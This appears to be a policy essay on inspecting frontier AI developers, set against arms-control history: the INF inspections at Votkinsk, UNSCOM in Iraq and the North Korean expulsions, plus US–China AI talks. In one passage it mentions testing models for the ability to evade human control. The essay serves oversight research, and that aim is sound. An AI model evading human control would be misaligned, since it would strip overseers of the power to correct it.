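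In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The agreement also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an audit firm could help design a company's controls and then give a favourable opinion of them, or accept a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

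### Government testers

US government testers rely on AI companies for access to models, though not for pay. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) notes that the review period is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version. The government cannot approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The Next Web reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI were already letting a federal testing centre, CAISI, examine models before release, but any company can decline.

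Outsiders cannot judge how rigorous the tests are. The White House completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, has a key role, but its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

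The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. If a company's documents are not enough to show compliance, or if a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access to the model through a software interface or to its source code, and can fine a company that refuses. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

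The table compares these arrangements by how independent the inspectors are of the company.

| Part of independence | Level 3 audit (proposed) | White House agreement | US government testing | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and pay | Strong: another source pays | Weak: the company hires the auditor | Strong: testers work for the government | Strong: the Commission appoints its own experts |
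| Choice of what to examine | Strong: any system or decision | Undefined | Weak: only models that companies offer | Fairly strong, but only on legal grounds |
| Control of the data | Mixed: some secrets stay in secure facilities | Undefined | Unclear, as the framework is secret | Fairly strong, under confidentiality rules |
| Publication | Mixed: the public gets a summary or redacted report | Weak: reports go to the company's board | Unclear, as the framework is secret | Fairly strong, but trade secrets stay protected |
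| Company's power to refuse | Limited: independent mediators settle disputes over access | High: it selects the auditor | High: it need not take part | Low: refusal can lead to a fine |

The Commission does best overall, although its power to evaluate models does not allow it to visit data centres to count chips. The White House agreement does worst, and the companies could improve it considerably by adopting Brundage and colleagues' rules on payment and scope.

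A foreign government would judge the same arrangements differently. NSA testers are independent of OpenAI but work for the US government, and the US Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that oversees the White House agreement. China would have little reason to believe the testers or the task force if they said an American laboratory was complying with a treaty. Domestic auditors could still help by preserving records for Chinese or international inspectors to check later.

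### Finding people who can do the job

Any AI inspectorate would compete for staff with the companies it inspected. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors come from fields with fewer well-paid alternatives.

The total cost would not be prohibitive. A hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about the price of 1,600 H100s in 2025. It would be harder to persuade governments to pay inspectors several times as much as other international officials.

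The best candidates for inspector would also have the closest ties to the industry. They might be lenient towards a former employer because they own shares in it or hope to return. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors. These protect independence, but an expert's knowledge might be out of date after a two-year wait, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months. The inspectorate could instead ban inspectors from examining their former employers and require them to sell their shares, but there are so few frontier companies that the ban would exclude many people from the inspections where they would be most useful.

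No single profession has all the necessary skills. Desai points out that AI specialists understand models and attacks, while professional auditors know how to test an organisation's controls and evidence. An inspection team would also need hardware engineers who can recognise altered chips and people who speak the host's language. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could subcontract work to specialists, but each additional firm would need to be checked for conflicts of interest.

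If the leading AI companies have 5,000 technical staff, as Scher and colleagues estimate, an inspectorate the size of the OPCW's would need the equivalent of one in fifty of them. Nationality could be a further obstacle, because most qualified candidates would probably have worked for American or Chinese companies, and each government would suspect those from the other side. Recruitment would be easier if the agreement stopped frontier development, as MIRI wants, because many researchers would need new jobs. Under Plan A, companies would keep competing for the same people.

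## Agreeing to inspections: the INF Treaty and the US–China talks of 2026

Even an inspectorate with neutral, well-paid staff cannot enter a data centre until the host state agrees. That agreement may give a rival evidence of good faith, because a state that intends to keep its promises has less reason to refuse inspectors. But a state may also accept inspections because it expects to learn more than it reveals, or offer them because it is sure the other side will refuse.

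### Three inspections or seven

The dispute in early 1963 over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban came at the end of a long negotiation. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) and a newspaper report from April 1963, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, show how the proposed number of inspections changed.

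| Date | Inspections a year the United States wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 4 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 (reportedly 30 over seven years) | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | None, for a partial ban | None |

The Soviet offer of December 1962 arose from a misunderstanding. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets believed the United States would accept two to four inspections, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then wrote to President Kennedy to accept an offer Kennedy had not made.

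Kennedy replied that he was encouraged that Khrushchev accepted the principle of inspections. But in his January answer, Khrushchev called inspections unnecessary and described the two or three a year purely as a concession to get a treaty. He often said that any more would amount to spying.

Even three inspections could have exposed a lot, because inspectors would have gone wherever instruments recorded an unexplained tremor, and Kennedy conceded that this might be next to a secret military base. He offered to accept any reasonable precautions on the inspectors' journey, but they would still have had to look around when they arrived.

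Some of the bargaining was for show. In 1962 Britain proposed a plan with fewer inspections than the American one. Kennedy was fairly sure Moscow would reject it and considered supporting it so that the Soviets would take the blame.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that the Soviet Union would permit no inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting records that Harriman saw no point in arguing and proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors. Negotiators initialled that treaty ten days later. Khrushchev's refusal cleared the way for this smaller agreement and was not a step towards confrontation.

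### How Moscow came to accept inspectors

The United States had been proposing inspections to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official American history from 1993. In an early breakthrough, the Stockholm Document of September 1986 let the members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact send teams of four officers to check on each other's large military exercises, and the host could not refuse. They carried out five of these inspections in 1987. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet Union also accepted in principle that missiles would be subject to intrusive inspections.

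Brookings' *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* attributes the change largely to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. He wanted better relations with the West so that reform at home could succeed, and he gave up one negotiating position after another despite opposition from many Soviet officials. The Soviets also badly wanted to be rid of the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which they may have believed could reach Moscow within minutes. They professed as much interest in verification as the Americans did, but made no concrete suggestions and often resisted American ones.

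American negotiators at first asked for short-notice access to any suspected site, which became known as "anywhere, anytime" inspection. The demand posed no risk to the United States while Moscow refused it, but once Moscow accepted the principle, Washington had to consider Soviet officers inspecting American weapons plants and intelligence facilities. Some American officials had doubts about such intrusive checks on American missiles, and in the summer of 1987 the United States dropped the demand.

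There was also a technical reason to ask for less. By then the two sides were moving towards a complete ban on these missiles, which is easier to verify than a limit because any missile found would be a violation. The final treaty let inspectors visit only the sites each side had listed. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first head of the American inspection agency, said it was "not an anytime/anywhere regime".

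The United States probably retreated because its bases and factories held other secrets, which it did not want to expose for the sake of a missile treaty. Moscow could have taken the retreat as proof that the United States was planning to cheat, but a refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating, especially when the inspectors would be free to go anywhere.

### What the inspectors did at Votkinsk and Magna

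Gorbachev and President Reagan signed the treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 1 July 1988, teams of ten inspectors checked the number of missiles at about 130 Soviet and 30 American sites against what the two governments had declared. Later teams watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

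Many of the missiles were in allied countries. As Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the United States needed a separate agreement with five European governments before Soviet inspectors could visit its bases there. An AI agreement that covered American or Chinese data centres abroad would need similar agreements with the host countries.

In the first year of the INF Treaty, the two sides had the right to more than 340 inspections, about a hundred times as many as the three Khrushchev had offered in 1963. But most were at known missile sites that the owner had agreed to close, so in one respect they were less intrusive than the inspections Khrushchev offered, which could have taken Americans almost anywhere in the Soviet Union.

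The hardest site to inspect was a missile factory at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Soviets disclosed only in the last weeks of negotiations that the two missiles had almost identical first stages. American officials feared that an SS-20 could leave the factory inside an SS-25's canister.

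Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory and watched its gates around the clock, but they could not go inside. They measured and weighed every railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened. They also planned to X-ray the railcars with a machine called CargoScan, partly to check the length of the missile's second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

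The Soviets received equivalent rights at a factory in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. The site was chosen mainly for reciprocity. Each week 400 to 500 vehicles left the factory, and the Soviets could inspect any with a large enough cargo. They lived in new apartments with a swimming pool and a tennis court, and gave talks to local clubs, always with an American escort.

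The system nearly broke down in March 1990. The Americans had just installed CargoScan, but Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to the way it stored images. On 1 March they refused to let a railcar through the machine. The Americans kept it under observation for eight days, until the Soviets removed it and sent out two more that had not been X-rayed. The American commander photographed the first railcar and had its canister opened, as the treaty allowed. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk.

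Although the Soviets had denied the Americans an important right under the treaty, they kept destroying their missiles and finished on time the following year. Inspections continued until 2001. The Americans could wait for the experts because they still had other ways to check the railcars. AI inspectors who depended on a single method would have less to rely on in a similar dispute.

### Why acceptance looked like a costly signal

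The Soviet decision to admit inspectors looked like a costly signal, an act that would require a state with hostile intentions to give up too much. Brookings calls the change unprecedented for a government so attached to secrecy. At Votkinsk, inspectors could see how many SS-25s were leaving the factory, although the treaty did not limit those missiles. Gorbachev also had to overcome resistance at home. If he had wanted only favourable publicity, he could have kept calling for a world without nuclear weapons, appeals that the West largely dismissed as posturing.

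Sceptics could reply that the inspections followed from a policy change that was already visible. Gorbachev had been abandoning old positions since 1986, and the Soviets had already admitted foreign officers to their military exercises under the Stockholm Document. Inspections were also less risky than they seemed. Both countries kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by hiding a few missiles such as the SS-20. The 1988 Los Angeles Times commentary *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* argued that the Soviets had almost no motive to cheat, and that people trust inspections most when they already believe the other side is complying.

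The order of events supports part of each view. The Soviet Union committed itself to very little when it accepted inspections in principle in 1986, and its negotiators kept resisting the details. The larger concession came in July 1988, when Americans arrived at the factory gates, but by then Western governments already had plenty of other evidence that Soviet policy had changed. The inspections probably did more to confirm the change than to reveal it, but they still mattered because they gave the United States regular evidence that did not depend on believing Gorbachev.

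### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China have not yet accepted inspections in principle. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president.

At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed a new dialogue. China announced the dialogue as an outcome of the summit, but the United States had issued no matching statement by July, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

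On 20 September in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Stanciuc reported that the American side excluded chip export controls, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen, from the talks.

Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. The American account said they had agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese account said that the two countries could continue their dialogue and prevent the misuse of AI, which had to remain under human control.

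Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement would be very hard to verify, since inspectors would need to see how each country's armed forces make decisions.

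None of these steps includes verification. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the September measures as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid an accidental conflict. Lonergan explains that they are not arms control because they neither restrain AI development nor change the balance of power, and nobody can verify or enforce them. The November understanding also fits Lonergan's description of confidence-building measures.

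Through an incident channel, a government learns only what its rival chooses to report, while an inspector can also find what the rival left out. A government therefore gives up little by agreeing to a channel, and its agreement is weak evidence of its intentions.

A communication channel can still be useful. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said it would help clarify facts early in a crisis and does not require the two countries to trust each other first (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). But it only works if someone answers, and American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

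The Stockholm Document, which came out of a conference on confidence-building, suggests how such measures might lead to more extensive ones. It gave states experience of admitting foreign officers before they agreed to missile inspections. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes a more modest start for AI: the United States and China would share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Inspectors could later use the same tests.

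The Asia Society expects at least a year or two of work to produce technical and political channels rather than an arms control treaty. It argues that neither government has an institution with both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to make commitments about them. Governments can build such institutions quickly once they have decided what to inspect, as the United States did for the INF Treaty. Reagan ordered an inspection agency created in January 1988, and its teams were in the Soviet Union by July. The agency could recruit officers who had served in missile units and knew exactly what to count. But the United States and China have not agreed on any limit for AI inspectors to check.

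### Who wants international oversight

Trump rejected international regulation of AI in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September (AFP, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). He took the same position in November, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

On the day of Trump's UN speech, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, joined by the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI crossed agreed thresholds. This comes closer to an inspectorate than anything in the US–China talks. But according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the United States, China, Britain, France,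 Japan and India did not sign. The signatories could inspect sites in their own countries, but they could not inspect most frontier development.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further in November and asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he considers international oversight necessary to keep AI under human control.

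China's position is less clear. At the White House, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Yet China did not sign the 21-country statement, and Lim and Kok report that it objects to measures that could stop it from catching up with the United States. China risks little by calling for cooperation while the United States is refusing. As with the American demand for "anywhere, anytime" inspections, its commitment would be tested only if the other side agreed.

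The most direct work on verification comes from outside government. In their paper of 24 November, Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western experts, examine how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that the two countries could check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and ways to develop verification methods that both countries would trust. They acknowledge that the methods are at different stages of development and need more testing. The paper gives future negotiators proposals from experts on both sides, though it does not commit either government.

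### What an offer of inspections would signal now

An offer to exchange inspectors would signal different things depending on which country made it. Lim and Kok describe China as slightly behind the United States, and, as Kokotajlo argued about Plan A, the country that is behind has more reason to want a deal. Daley adds that monitoring would give that country earlier warning of the leader's progress. If China made the offer, Washington would learn little about Chinese intentions, because China could gain from slowing American laboratories or seeing inside them whether or not it meant to keep the agreement.

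American officials would probably suspect spying in any case. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. After such an accusation, a Chinese request for whole-lab inspection, which includes access to code and internal messages, would look to American officials much like another way to get the same information.

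An American offer would be more informative, since the United States has more to lose by opening its laboratories. But Beijing could see it as containment, as Friedman expects it would see Plan A, especially if the offer came with a limit on training imposed while China was still behind. Continued export controls would strengthen that suspicion, because China would be accepting inspections of the chips it had while the United States stopped it from buying more.

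Either country could make its offer more credible by going first. The United States, for instance, could invite Chinese experts to watch a check at one of its own data centres before asking for the same access. This would reveal valuable information and probably provoke opposition at home, as Gorbachev's concessions did. A request to check only one narrow claim would arouse less suspicion of spying.

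A government should also be wary of offering more than it is willing to accept itself. According to Brookings, some American officials backed Reagan's original proposal to eliminate all intermediate-range missiles because they expected the Soviets to reject it. Gorbachev eventually agreed, and Reagan had to overrule advisers who no longer wanted the deal. If a government made an AI offer expecting its rival to refuse, then withdrew it when the rival accepted, its next offer would be harder to believe.

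Accepting inspections would be a bigger risk with AI than it was with intermediate-range missiles. The INF Treaty left the United States and the Soviet Union each with enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack even if the other cheated. Daley doubts that AI offers comparable protection, because the winner of a race might gain a lasting monopoly. A government that opened its laboratories despite that danger would send a stronger signal than Gorbachev did, but the danger also makes governments less likely to open them.

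## Iraq and North Korea: inspectors withdrawn and inspectors expelled

Gorbachev chose to admit inspectors, but Iraq admitted them in 1991 because it had lost a war, and North Korea did so in 1992 under heavy pressure from Moscow. UN inspectors resumed work in Iraq on 27 November 2002 after almost four years away, and exactly a month later North Korea ordered its inspectors to leave. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, where inspectors had found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but took no military action against North Korea.

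### Why Iraq could not prove it had disarmed

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Economic sanctions would stay in place until it did. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with the rest. Both had reason to distrust Iraqi declarations. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite earlier IAEA inspections, which concentrated on declared sites.

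Iraq destroyed its banned weapons in the summer of 1991, but in secret, with no inspectors there to confirm it. In August 1995, President Saddam Hussein ordered officials to cooperate fully. But they kept acting as if they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center seminar summary *Cheater’s Dilemma*.

The political scientist Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in a longer study also called *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains that honesty was unattractive because new admissions would make the lifting of sanctions less likely, though continued denial would also keep them in place. Saddam also had trouble getting subordinates to follow orders. According to the findings of the American-led search after the invasion, reported by PBS (2004), he believed that chemical weapons had helped Iraq in its war with Iran and wanted the world to think he had more than he did.

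In March 1999 the Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* judged that UNSCOM had dismantled most of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. UNSCOM could not account for everything, and Iraq could not produce convincing records of what it had destroyed.

### Hidden antennas

Iraq complained for years that foreign governments were using UNSCOM to spy. The United States and UNSCOM replied that Iraqi concealment made intrusive methods necessary. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, found that both claims were true.

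UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996, with Iraq's consent, relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio. The American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations, some of which were close to important links in Iraq's military network, and used them to intercept messages between commanders and their troops. UNSCOM's leaders had not agreed to this, and it did not help their search for weapons. American officials had considered how discovery would damage international inspections, but thought discovery unlikely.

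Gellman's sources were anonymous, and Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first head, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relays apart and should have noticed the antennas. The US government would neither confirm nor deny it. But it had already admitted to a separate operation, which UNSCOM's leaders knew about, to listen to the radios of Iraq's security services. The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes press reports that intelligence gathered through UNSCOM helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. Iraq's resistance to inspectors was therefore partly a reasonable defence against a country that was preparing to bomb it. In Cankaya's system for AI data centres, the host checks every signal that leaves the monitoring equipment, which is meant to prevent this kind of abuse.

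### Two withdrawals in five weeks

Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and stopped the remaining monitoring on 31 October. The United States and Britain began preparing to attack. On the evening of 10 November Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM, withdrew all its staff for their safety. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, learnt of this by telephone at 3.30am and was furious, according to Britain's official Iraq Inquiry. On 14 November Iraq promised full cooperation, just in time to prevent the strikes, and the inspectors went back four days later.

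On 15 December the two inspectorates reported on whether Iraq had kept its promise. The IAEA said it had received enough cooperation to do its work. Butler said that Iraq had withheld documents and blocked some inspections. He also saw "clear evidence" that Iraq had emptied suspected sites before inspectors arrived (Inter Press Service, 1998). Iraq did obstruct some visits, but a site could also have been empty because it had never held weapons.

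The United States and Britain had ordered an attack on 13 December, before these reports arrived, expecting Butler's verdict to be negative, according to the Arms Control Association's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq*. AFP (1998) reported that UN staff were flying out of Baghdad on the morning of 16 December. The bombing began that night, while the Security Council was still discussing the reports, and lasted 70 hours.

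The official aim of the strikes was to weaken Iraq's banned weapons programmes and its ability to threaten its neighbours. But the target list included palaces, security forces and an oil refinery, and left out suspected chemical and biological factories. Defense Secretary William Cohen explained that some of those factories also did civilian work. President Clinton said the best way to end the Iraqi threat was a new Iraqi government.

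Anyone who saw the inspectors leave in November or December had good reason to expect an attack. The departures revealed an American and British decision to attack, but added nothing to what was known about Iraq's weapons. People later forgot who had made that decision. The media watchdog FAIR found that the Washington Post correctly reported Butler's withdrawal of the inspectors at the time, but later repeatedly wrote that Iraq had expelled them. Readers who believe that a government expelled inspectors are more likely to conclude that it had weapons to hide.

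Iraq then refused to let the inspectors return. Its leaders said UNSCOM's mission had ended with the bombing and that they would discuss monitoring only once sanctions were gone. The United States answered that without inspections the sanctions would be permanent. Russia, China and France wanted to lift the sanctions and monitor Iraq for new weapons instead. The United States and Britain had lost their main source of information about Iraq by attacking, and had divided the Security Council over how to replace it.

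### How the estimates drifted

For the next four years Western intelligence agencies had to rely on satellites, intercepted messages and defectors. They had little new evidence, but their estimates became more alarming. In December 2000 American agencies still thought Iraq had taken no major steps to revive its nuclear programme. By October 2002 most of them had concluded that it was reviving the programme, mainly because it had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they took to be parts for uranium centrifuges. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought, correctly, that the tubes were for ordinary rockets.

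The same estimate stated that Iraq had biological weapons and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents. Much of the case for biological weapons came from a single defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories that did not exist. For the chemical weapons, analysts relied on Iraq's past behaviour and on the gaps in UNSCOM's accounts. They gradually came to assume that Iraq still had any material it could not prove it had destroyed.

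Inspectors could have tested many of these claims by visiting the sites. Without inspectors, analysts could treat a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment, and Iraq's history of deception made that plausible.

### The inspectors return to Iraq

The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) had replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. The United Nations employed its staff directly instead of borrowing them from governments, to prevent another spying scandal. Iraq refused to admit inspectors until September 2002, when it agreed to let them in under the threat of an American invasion. In November the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm.

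UNMOVIC carried out about 730 inspections at more than 400 sites in under four months. It found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that could fly slightly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq had destroyed about 70 of these missiles by the time the inspectors left. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, complained in January that Iraq had still not genuinely accepted disarmament. By 7 March he considered Iraq more cooperative and thought the remaining work would take months. He also warned against assuming that weapons existed just because nobody could account for them. On the same day Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

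The American government interpreted the same events differently. In February Secretary of State Colin Powell played the Security Council an intercepted order to remove the words "nerve agents" from Iraqi radio instructions, as proof of concealment. Records captured after the invasion suggest that the officers were trying to get rid of anything that might look like a violation. Like Butler's emptied buildings, the order was consistent with either hiding weapons or trying to appear compliant.

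Iraqi officials were still arguing among themselves about what to disclose and what to deny, as Braut-Hegghammer described in a talk at the University of Oxford.

Blix had asked for more time, but on 17 March, after the United States advised the UN to get its people out, Annan ordered the inspectors to leave. They flew out the next day, and the invasion began on 20 March. As in 1998, their departure reflected a decision in Washington and was a reliable warning of an attack.

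The search that followed found no stockpiles. Charles Duelfer, who led it, told the US Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 war, as Kerr reported in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. But Duelfer also found that Saddam had wanted to escape sanctions while keeping the ability to start again, according to the Iraq Inquiry's summary.

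According to PBS, Duelfer also said that letting the inspectors in had been a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles. This was harder to see at the time, because Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme from inspectors before 1991 and might have hoped to do so again. With an American army gathering on its border, it had little to lose by trying. The better evidence came from what inspectors found, or failed to find, when they followed up Western intelligence.

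### The missing plutonium at Yongbyon

In 1985, North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids most states from acquiring nuclear weapons. It did not admit inspectors under the treaty until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

IAEA inspectors took samples from equipment at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site. Americium builds up in plutonium as it ages, so they could estimate when the North Koreans had separated it. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) reports that the samples pointed to three separation operations between 1989 and 1991. IAEA officials estimated that North Korea might have 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one or two bombs.

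The inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to hold waste from this work, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, its nearest equivalent to a challenge inspection, and North Korea refused that too. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

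Inspectors could also have found out how much plutonium was missing by measuring fuel rods from known positions in North Korea's small reactor. This would have tested North Korea's claim that the reactor still held its original fuel. If North Korea had replaced that fuel earlier, the old load could have supplied plutonium for bombs. But in May 1994 the operators unloaded the reactor hastily and in a way that made this check impossible, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

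The unloaded rods held enough plutonium for five or six more bombs, as Sigal notes in *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*. US Defense Secretary William Perry drew up a plan to destroy the Yongbyon plant with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. In the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017), Perry recalled being confident that the attack would work without spreading radiation. He decided against it because he expected North Korea to retaliate against South Korea and start a much larger war.

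On 16 June 1994 Clinton and his advisers met to discuss how to defend South Korea. Former President Jimmy Carter, who was in Pyongyang, reported that North Korea was ready to negotiate. In October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil and two modern reactors, which are less suited to making bombs. The United States came closer to attacking North Korea over the lost evidence from the reactor in 1994 than it did over the expulsion of inspectors in 2002.

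### What the freeze left out

IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously from 1994 and confirmed that the freeze was holding. But the Agreed Framework limited them to the frozen facilities, so they could not look for secret sites elsewhere until much of the work on the new reactors was complete. The dispute over how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1992 also remained unresolved after 17 rounds of talks.

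In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The freeze did not cover the programme, and inspectors at Yongbyon could not have seen it. Perry and his former Pentagon colleague Ash Carter wrote in *The Crisis Last Time*, published in The New York Times, that American intelligence had long suspected nuclear work outside Yongbyon. Peh and Park argue that the treaty and the IAEA still worked in North Korea, because they exposed violations in time for other states to respond. That argument is fair for 1992, when the samples revealed the missing plutonium, but less convincing for the years of the freeze, when the states that negotiated the deal had given up the right to search.

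In November the United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries in response to the enrichment programme. North Korea then ended the freeze. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002) records what followed.

| December 2002 | North Korea | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Announces that it will restart its reactors to produce electricity; asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras | Asks it not to act alone; proposes a meeting of experts |
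| 14 | Replies that the freeze concerns only itself and the United States | Asks for time to work out which equipment has to stay |
| 21 | Cuts most of the seals at the reactor | Sends a list of the equipment that has to stay |
| 22 | Cuts the seals and disables the cameras at the pond that holds more than 8,000 used fuel rods | |
| 23–24 | Does the same at the plant that separates plutonium; cuts seals at the fuel factory | Asks on 26 December to reinstall the equipment; gets no reply |
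| 27 | Tells the inspectors to leave | Replies that the safeguards agreement requires them to stay |
| 31 | | The last two inspectors leave |

The expulsion was the last step in a breakdown that had lasted more than two months. North Korea's official legal justification was that the inspectors had been there to monitor the freeze, so their task ended with it. The IAEA replied that a separate safeguards agreement under the NPT remained in force regardless of the freeze.

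The order in which North Korea cut the seals was more revealing than its explanation. If North Korea had only wanted electricity, it would have had to unseal its reactor, but it would have had no urgent need to uncover the old fuel rods or restart the plutonium plant. It said it was preparing the plant for the safe storage of future waste. Carter and Perry warned in January 2003 that within weeks North Korea could extract enough plutonium from the rods for about five bombs, and could then move it anywhere.

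At the time, though, bargaining was also a reasonable explanation. North Korea had provoked a crisis in 1993 and gained the Agreed Framework from it. It now wanted the oil shipments to resume and a promise that the United States would not attack. The IAEA could only report that it could no longer verify whether nuclear material was going into weapons.

### Leaving the treaty with a day's notice

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. In its statement, in KCNA's *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), it blamed American hostility and called the IAEA a servant of the United States. It denied any intention to make nuclear weapons, said its activities "at this stage" would be peaceful, and offered to prove this through inspections agreed with the United States alone. At the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People’s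 Republic of Korea* (2003), its ambassador warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

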